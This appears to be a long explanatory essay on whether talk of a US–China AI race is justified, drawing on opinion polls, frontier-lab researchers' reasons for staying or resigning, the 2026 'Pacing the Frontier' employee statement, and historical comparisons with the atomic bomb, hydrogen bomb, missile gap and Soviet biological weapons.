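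China's published plans do not suggest that its leaders have adopted the American view. Liu found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, which aims to spread practical uses of AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. This is some evidence that almost a decade of American race talk has not had a strong effect on China, though secret plans could look different. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the more cautious claim that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold.

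In the United States, talk of an AI race has made cooperating with China politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Even so, Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to continue their own dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen that November.

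### Public opinion on speed, safety and China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025, RAND researchers asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. 72% gave it at least a 6, including 37% who gave it a 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Also, 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher.

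A newer survey found less intense support. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. About 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. The top two answers were more common among Republicans than Democrats (54% against 34%) and among people aged 65 or older than those under 30 (56% against 26%). The two surveys' results may differ less than they seem to, because someone who rates leadership 6 out of 10 might also call it "somewhat important".

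When pollsters ask people to choose between safety and speed in AI development, most choose safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Yet 79% of the same people said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group funded by Schmidt that promotes American leadership in AI, so it had no obvious reason to want respondents to favor safety rules over speed.

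The Gallup question did not name a rival, but naming China does not seem to reverse the answer. From April 3 to 7, 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules. Even among Republicans, more supported regulation than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

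Two polls from September 2026 show the same mixture of views. In one, conducted by CBS News and YouGov from September 16 to 18, most of the 2,051 adults interviewed wanted AI development to slow down, but most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Both could happen if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to allow a slower pace.

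In the other poll, by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

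The claim seems to have persuaded officials more than voters. Most American voters want their country to lead, but federal policy since 2025 has put speed before rules more than they want. Support for regulation also extends beyond the United States. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that agreement that AI needs regulation was strongest in China, Britain and the United States.

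### Does race framing reduce support for regulation?

Nobody appears to have published a good experiment that answers this question. The nearest is a survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report. The researchers told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly chose some respondents to read one of three short news articles. One article urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war. Of these, one quoted Elon Musk and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity.

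All participants then rated their agreement with two policies: investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race. The article about staying ahead barely changed people's answers. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while the Hawking article had little effect. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many people saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

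The experiment cannot show the effect of race framing, because even the people who read no article had just heard that a race was beginning. It also included no question about regulation of AI companies. Researchers could test this better by randomly giving some people a neutral description of AI and others a description of a race with China, then asking everyone the same question about safety rules.

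Ordinary polls with several wordings are a poor way to measure the effect of framing. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). But the questions described different policies, from testing for national security risks to mandatory safety standards, so the range does not show how much the framing mattered. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join.

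### The case that the rivalry is real

Defenders of the race argument reply that China's ambitions do not depend on what Americans say. China announced its 2030 goal before the American campaign had properly begun, and its labs are now only months behind. Even Werner, who criticizes the rhetoric, believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. She accepts that AI companies could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed to advanced AI and Washington were falling behind, but she did not think this was the case in 2024.

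In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although most measurements of released models show the United States ahead. The public therefore does not underrate China's technology, but it may underrate what losing would mean. A voter who accepts "falling behind China" may imagine weaker exports or less capable chatbots, whereas Amodei imagines a government that can disarm every other country. People might answer differently if the question described that outcome, but a fair question would also have to describe what could go wrong if both countries raced.

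RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership in it as more important, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and education. But these people were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND attributes their concern for leadership to the opportunities AI offered, and fear of China to people's general views of the country.

At a Johns Hopkins conference in April 2026, a moderator asked whether "rivalry" was the right word for technology relations between the United States and China. Kuo (2026), in *The China Debate We're Not Having*, summarizes one answer as "yes, because both sides believe it is". This is a serious objection to the hope of ending the rivalry by changing how Americans talk, because Chinese leaders might go on competing anyway. It also implies that beliefs help sustain the rivalry, as in an assurance game, where each side needs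 a reason to trust the other before it can safely stop.

Another panelist, the political scientist Jeff Ding, accepts that the countries are competing but calls the contest a "diffusion marathon", decided by how widely each country uses AI. A government that agreed with him would still try to outdo China but would have little reason to skip safety tests to reach AGI a few months sooner.

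## How does the claim affect researchers?

Some researchers at frontier labs believe they are helping to build something that could kill everyone. One of their main reasons for continuing is that a rival would otherwise build it first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this reasoning in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself could play an important part in the disaster. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify building it, and that the only good justification is that someone else might build it instead.

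Some researchers argue that refusing the work would change nothing, because someone else would do it. Others argue that careful people should do the work so that it isn't left to careless ones.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) gave it as one reason why people who want to do good might take a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, and donate the money. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours warned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that people often misused the argument. It accepted that replaceability makes a person's true effect in a job smaller than it looks, but usually rejected the conclusion that the harm someone does in a job therefore doesn't matter.

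Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher turns down a job at a lab. There is an 80% chance that the lab quickly hires someone 90% as productive, and a 20% chance that the post stays empty. The lab can then expect 72% of the work the researcher would have done, so the refusal still loses it the other 28%, even though it can probably replace the researcher.

The difference between a researcher's work and what a replacement would have done may be larger at a frontier lab. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a job offer is evidence that the lab expects the candidate to outperform the next-best applicant. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case for not doing harmful work oneself, even if it would get done anyway.

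The argument that someone else would take the job also fails when many researchers use it at once. Each can truthfully say that their own departure would barely slow the lab, because it could easily replace them from a long list of applicants. But if a thousand researchers refused to work there, the list would run out and the lab could not continue. The lab can find replacements partly because they too believe that someone else would take the job.

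Companies can also be wrong to assume that a rival would simply take their place. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this would happen if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed and said its own product was too dangerous to build. Such an announcement might change what governments and other labs do, while one researcher's refusal seldom does.

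AI will probably make researchers easier to replace, since agents already do much of the labs' research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz expects lab employees to lose their leverage over time. If he is right, a researcher's refusal has more effect now than it will later.

### "Better that careful people do it"

This argument assumes that someone will build the dangerous system anyway, that careful people will make it safer, and that the safety they add outweighs the speed they add. Carlsmith thinks the argument probably holds for Anthropic. A frontier lab can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he admits that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of counting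 on the company to do the right thing at a crippling commercial cost, which is when its caution would matter most.

A researcher who claims that someone else would do the harmful part of a job just as well, but that no one else could do the useful part, needs a reason for the difference. People who study how to control AI may have one, because safety jobs are very hard to fill, according to 80,000 Hours. That reason doesn't apply to most of the people who train larger models or sell them. 80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of jobs at frontier labs mainly speed up AI, and generally advises people not to take them.

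If everyone reasons this way, every lab can recruit people who are worried about AI. Staff at each of three labs may believe their own lab is the most careful. At least two of the three groups are wrong, but their work makes all three labs faster. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic started with a version of this belief.

Carlsmith considers the objection that a racer should follow whatever policy it wants all racers to follow, which would mean stopping. He replies that some competitors intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so his own choice gives them no reason to stop. This is a good reply to the idea that careful people could end the race by quitting, but their quitting might still slow it. The reply leaves open whether a slower race with fewer careful people would be safer.

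### Influence from the inside

Defenders of working at a lab say that insiders have stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders, and can influence the lab by objecting when they see something dangerous. But 80,000 Hours advises people not to take a job mainly to change a lab's culture, because protesting will often make no difference and could backfire.

The lab also influences the researcher. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. Owning shares in the lab adds a financial conflict of interest. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic, at least at first, while acknowledging that dropping out of the race could cost shareholders a great deal. Anyone who holds shares and advises the company on safety has the same conflict.

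Insiders' knowledge helps the public only if they can share it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another forum post, agrees that an insider who could warn of danger would be useful, but doubts how well this would work. Carlsmith negotiated his terms in advance. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he speaks only for himself.

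### A resignation and a reply

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research into training AI models, most of it at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

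Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also quotes his challenge to the replaceability argument, in which he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. Calcalist reports that he thinks preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

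Coxon's warning is hard to dismiss as marketing because he gave up money to make it. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had some in OpenAI. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he feared it would have to cut corners in the future, not that he had seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He also said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed to help justify pushing ahead. His account is therefore good evidence of how some staff justify the race, but weaker evidence of how it has affected Anthropic's safety work.

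Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In his reply, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, later clarified that he considered current models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

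Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, gave a similar account in a personal capacity. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that the most senior employees are the most concerned.

Coxon and Hubinger could both have made the right choice. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model and a major source of its capabilities. Hubinger works on making models safe. Someone who accepts the advice from 80,000 Hours could tell Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay without contradicting themselves. But if the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried on average, which could make a lab less careful.

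### *Pacing the Frontier*

Six weeks earlier, both men had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the need for a way to slow down. It appeared on July 28 with the signatures of more than a thousand employees of AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research.

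akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list to GitHub under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, and most of the others at OpenAI, Google or Meta. Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders. The statement was no revolt against management. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

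The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One reason is practical, since no lab can confirm that its rivals have slowed down until someone builds the tools to check. Dawn Song of Meta argued that nobody could safely invent those tools in the middle of a crisis. The other reason is political. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz thinks the wording let people sign even if they doubted it was time to slow down.

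The wording also hid large disagreements, which are visible in the personal comments that 70 signatories had left by the end of the first day:

- **Whether to slow down soon.** Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- **Whether pacing would help.** Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned one. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively.
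- **Who should be in charge.** Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any government tools would not be "expansive or excessive", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would put AI in a few people's hands.
- **What to do about China.** Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.

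Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, welcomed the statement but thought it understated the danger. He called its opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", a very mild way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilization. Mowshowitz partly agreed, but thought many fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

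### How a public list could help

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

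This matters in an assurance game, where each lab will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. In the earlier example, a lab expects to do better by pacing only if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to pace. Suppose two labs both want to slow down together, but each thinks the other is only 20% likely to pace. Each expects a payoff of 10 from pacing and 12 from racing, so both race. If a public statement raises each lab's estimate to 50%, each expects 25 from pacing and 22.5 from racing, so both can slow down even though their preferences haven't changed.

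A private assurance might not be enough. Suppose one lab learns that its rival is willing to pace itself, but thinks the rival still expects it to race. The first lab will then expect the rival to race out of fear, and will race too. A public list reduces this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Jeff Klingner of Google made the same argument about people in China and the United States, but a petition to the US government, mostly from employees of American companies, is little evidence of what Chinese labs want.

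A signature is also weak evidence that a lab intends to pace. A lab that secretly planned to race would still have a reason to sign, because it wants its rival to pace: its payoff is 40 if it races alone and only 5 if both race. The request for tools makes the statement somewhat more believable, because a lab that planned to cheat would not want anyone to be able to check. But if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge won't help. The statement could even encourage a race, because every government can learn from it that the leading labs think they are close to automating their own research.

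### The people who did not sign

The table compares the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the count, which is from the evening of July 28.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The more than 90% of employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Some may not have seen it on its first day, and others may have thought it too weak, too strong or pointless. The employee totals probably also include many people who do no research. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior staff, which would make the signatories unrepresentative of their companies. The figures also don't measure how strongly signatories feel, since Hadfield and Clyde each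 count once. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, some people may have found it easier to sign than not to.

In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. According to Nolan, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and a 10% chance when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI. These answers show that the worry extended beyond a few labs and existed before the present race intensified. They do not show what respondents thought of racing, because someone who sees a 10% risk might want everyone to stop or might want a careful lab to win.

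A more useful survey would anonymously ask a random sample of lab employees whether their own lab should slow down if its rivals did, and whether it should if they did not. An employee who answered yes to the first and no to the second could be describing an assurance game. Pachocki has since gone further than the statement he signed. In September, according to Axios, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

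## Were such fears borne out in weapons races?

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb did so because they feared someone worse would build it first, and some researchers at AI labs have the same reason for their work today. Governments have since opened many of their archives, so historians can compare what Americans feared during the Second World War and the Cold War with what their rivals were doing. Germany had given up on a wartime atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had four launchers for long-range missiles when American forecasters had expected it to have well over a hundred. But Washington was right to suspect that the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviets secretly built biological weapons after signing a treaty against them.

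### The German bomb

Physicists who had fled Europe, such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Scientists in Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, still worked there. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be up to two years ahead.

The American government had little information to check this fear against. An article in The New York Review of Books describes the evidence as hints. Germany was collecting heavy water, for example, and nobody could think of any use for it except to cause a chain reaction in uranium.

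Germany had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, around the time the US Army was taking over the American project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) explains that German physicists and Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Its physicists continued their research but never turned it into an industrial program, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

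American officials learned this more than two years later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The documents and scientists that Alsos captured the following spring confirmed his conclusion.

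The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and tested its first bomb in July 1945. In *Rotblat Account*, written four decades later, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat does not claim to remember the exact words, but the remark shocked him because he had joined the project only to stop Hitler from having the sole atomic bomb. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

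Rotblat also described why others stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral doubts and were happy to let someone else decide how to use their work. The German threat had persuaded many of them to start, but by 1944 they had other reasons to continue.

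Rotblat's departure could not start a debate because security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. They had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the file's details were invented, but he still had to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife.

None of this shows that the scientists were wrong to start. The Bulletin article, though critical of arms races, accepts that they were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Christian Ruhl, who later co-wrote that article, had warned against hindsight bias in an online discussion of the same history. He argued that people facing great uncertainty should weigh the possible outcomes, which in this case included a murderous regime getting the bomb first.

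The inequality for deciding whether to race supported racing in 1942 but not by the end of 1944. In 1942 the chance of a German bomb seemed substantial, and a German monopoly would have been a disaster, so even a modest reduction in that chance was worth a great deal. By the end of 1944 the chance was close to zero, and racing could not reduce it further. By then the Manhattan Project was also likely to bring a Soviet bomb sooner, because Soviet spies were stealing its secrets.

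### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, much earlier than the United States had expected. In response, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote to his fellow commissioners.

The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority program.

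Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. They hoped to set an example, but their argument did not depend on Soviet leaders following it. They thought that American work on the Super would not deter Soviet work, and that the United States could bear coming second because it could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb. They wrote that even without inspections, other countries would very probably detect a test.

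The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the US armed forces, argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books. On January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he replied that "we have no choice." The meeting took seven minutes. According to Oxford University Press, Truman had already made up his mind.

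Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do, not whether it was building the hydrogen bomb or might agree not to. His advisers could not have told him that. David Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program until the first Soviet test in August 1953.

The Soviet Union did have a hydrogen bomb program. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, German Goncharov used Russian archives to show that the Soviet government ordered work on the bomb on June 10, 1948, almost 20 months before Truman's announcement. The order followed a report from Klaus Fuchs, a former Manhattan Project physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that the report was so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort. At the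 time, the United States was doing only limited theoretical work. Each government therefore started its main effort believing that the other might already be ahead.

The Soviet Union probably would not have held back of its own accord even if the United States had. Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders ever hesitated, and noted that Oppenheimer and his allies never gave solid reasons to expect that they would. Andrei Sakharov, who conceived the design of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

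American restraint might still have slowed the Soviet program. Holloway reports that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 all made the Soviet effort more urgent. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, estimated what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and begun a crash program only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The table shows his dates for each country's first full-scale hydrogen bomb, from *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviet device of 1953 was a smaller and less advanced design.

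| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **York's worst plausible case** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| **York's most likely case** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have been about level, and the United States would have kept its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Strauss believed the United States would have been at the Soviet Union's mercy. Bundy called that conclusion "almost surely nonsense", but added that no president could have avoided severe political damage if the Soviet Union had appeared to take the lead.

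Later evidence weakens part of York's argument. He thought Soviet scientists might have learned how to build a better bomb by studying fallout from the 1952 American test. But Goncharov's research, as reported by Holloway, indicates that they learned nothing useful from the fallout. American restraint might therefore have delayed them by less than York supposed.

Bundy thought that Truman had made the right choice between the two options he was given, but that nobody had offered him a third, which was to propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure that such a weapon worked without testing it, and each could detect the other's tests from outside, as the United States had done in 1949. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting a ban. But only a few people knew about the debate, and Truman wanted to decide before the public joined in.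 Bundy said that nobody had asked Stalin to accept a ban, but he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground before they could strike back.

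The table compares the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that US intelligence agencies forecast in a February 1960 estimate with the number that existed. The figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that the agency declassified in 2011.

| | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| **Mid-1961** | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
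| **Mid-1962** | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| **Mid-1963** | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have at least 35 times as many launchers in mid-1961 as it actually had. They had watched it test its first ICBM repeatedly and assumed that it would build large numbers. But the missile was huge and its fuel was hard to store, and nobody in Washington knew that Soviet leaders had therefore decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

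The agencies searched hard for launch sites. In the spring of 1960, a working group studied about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the known test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large program would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers and should have left many visible signs, so the absence of evidence baffled them. The Air Force concluded that the searchers were missing the evidence.

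Estimates then moved further apart. In August 1960 the agencies admitted in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* (US State Department) that they still could not positively identify a single operational launch site. Yet for mid-1963 the Army and Navy forecast 200 launchers, the director of the CIA 400, and the Air Force 700. Parkinson and Potter note that the estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

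Better intelligence ended the dispute. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the US State Department later published. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist at RAND, later wrote that the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs at the time, ten times the Soviet number.

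In the same paper, the agencies made a much better forecast. They now expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Air Force disagreed and expected about 250. The agencies had also been roughly right about medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds of them, mostly within range of Europe. The Soviet threat was therefore real, although the Soviet Union did not have the lead in long-range missiles that Americans had feared.

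Several groups gained from that fear. John F. Kennedy used it in his successful 1960 presidential campaign, saying that "we are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union", as quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The Air Force was asking for more bombers and missiles. President Dwight Eisenhower suspected that missile makers were stirring up demand for their products, and Time gave the example of an outspoken vice president at Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM.

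They may still have believed what they said. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says it is difficult to judge the motives of Kennedy or the Air Force, and notes that Kennedy relied on estimates that the intelligence agencies later lowered. According to Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Kennedy received an intelligence briefing during the campaign that covered the gap, but the agencies were still arguing about the gap at the time. Official forecasts had also confused the public. Until January 1960 they described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, which many people took to mean how many it would build. Truman's question about the hydrogen bomb had blurred the same distinction.

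The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association reports that when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans "believed in our power". A country that is behind can gain by appearing to be ahead, but doing so may also frighten its rival into building more.

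Kennedy's administration learned in 1961 that the United States was ahead, yet it still built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and overtook the American total around 1970. It had probably wanted several hundred missiles anyway, so the American build-up was not the only cause. The Bulletin article argues that the rush also hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

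### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, partly because it feared that Germany and Japan were doing so. Japan had a large program, but Hitler had forbidden offensive work. After the war, the United States mainly feared the Soviet Union, and American intelligence knew little about its activities.

On November 25, 1969, without waiting for an answer to that question, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defense. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that acted slowly and depended on the weather, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that a rich country had little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

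The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

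The first strong hint came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons program, but some scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led the team that traced the victims and showed in 1994 that they had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory.

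The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical evidence for the premise that a rival will continue regardless of what the other side does. The United States ended its program first, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union then expanded its own program. Distrust helped to sustain it. Ken Alibek, who became deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too, partly because the treaty gave neither side a way to check.

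The case is also evidence against the premise that falling behind means ruin. The Soviet Union had a large lead in biological weapons for about two decades but gained no visible military or political advantage from them. Most of the people its program is known to have killed were Soviet citizens.

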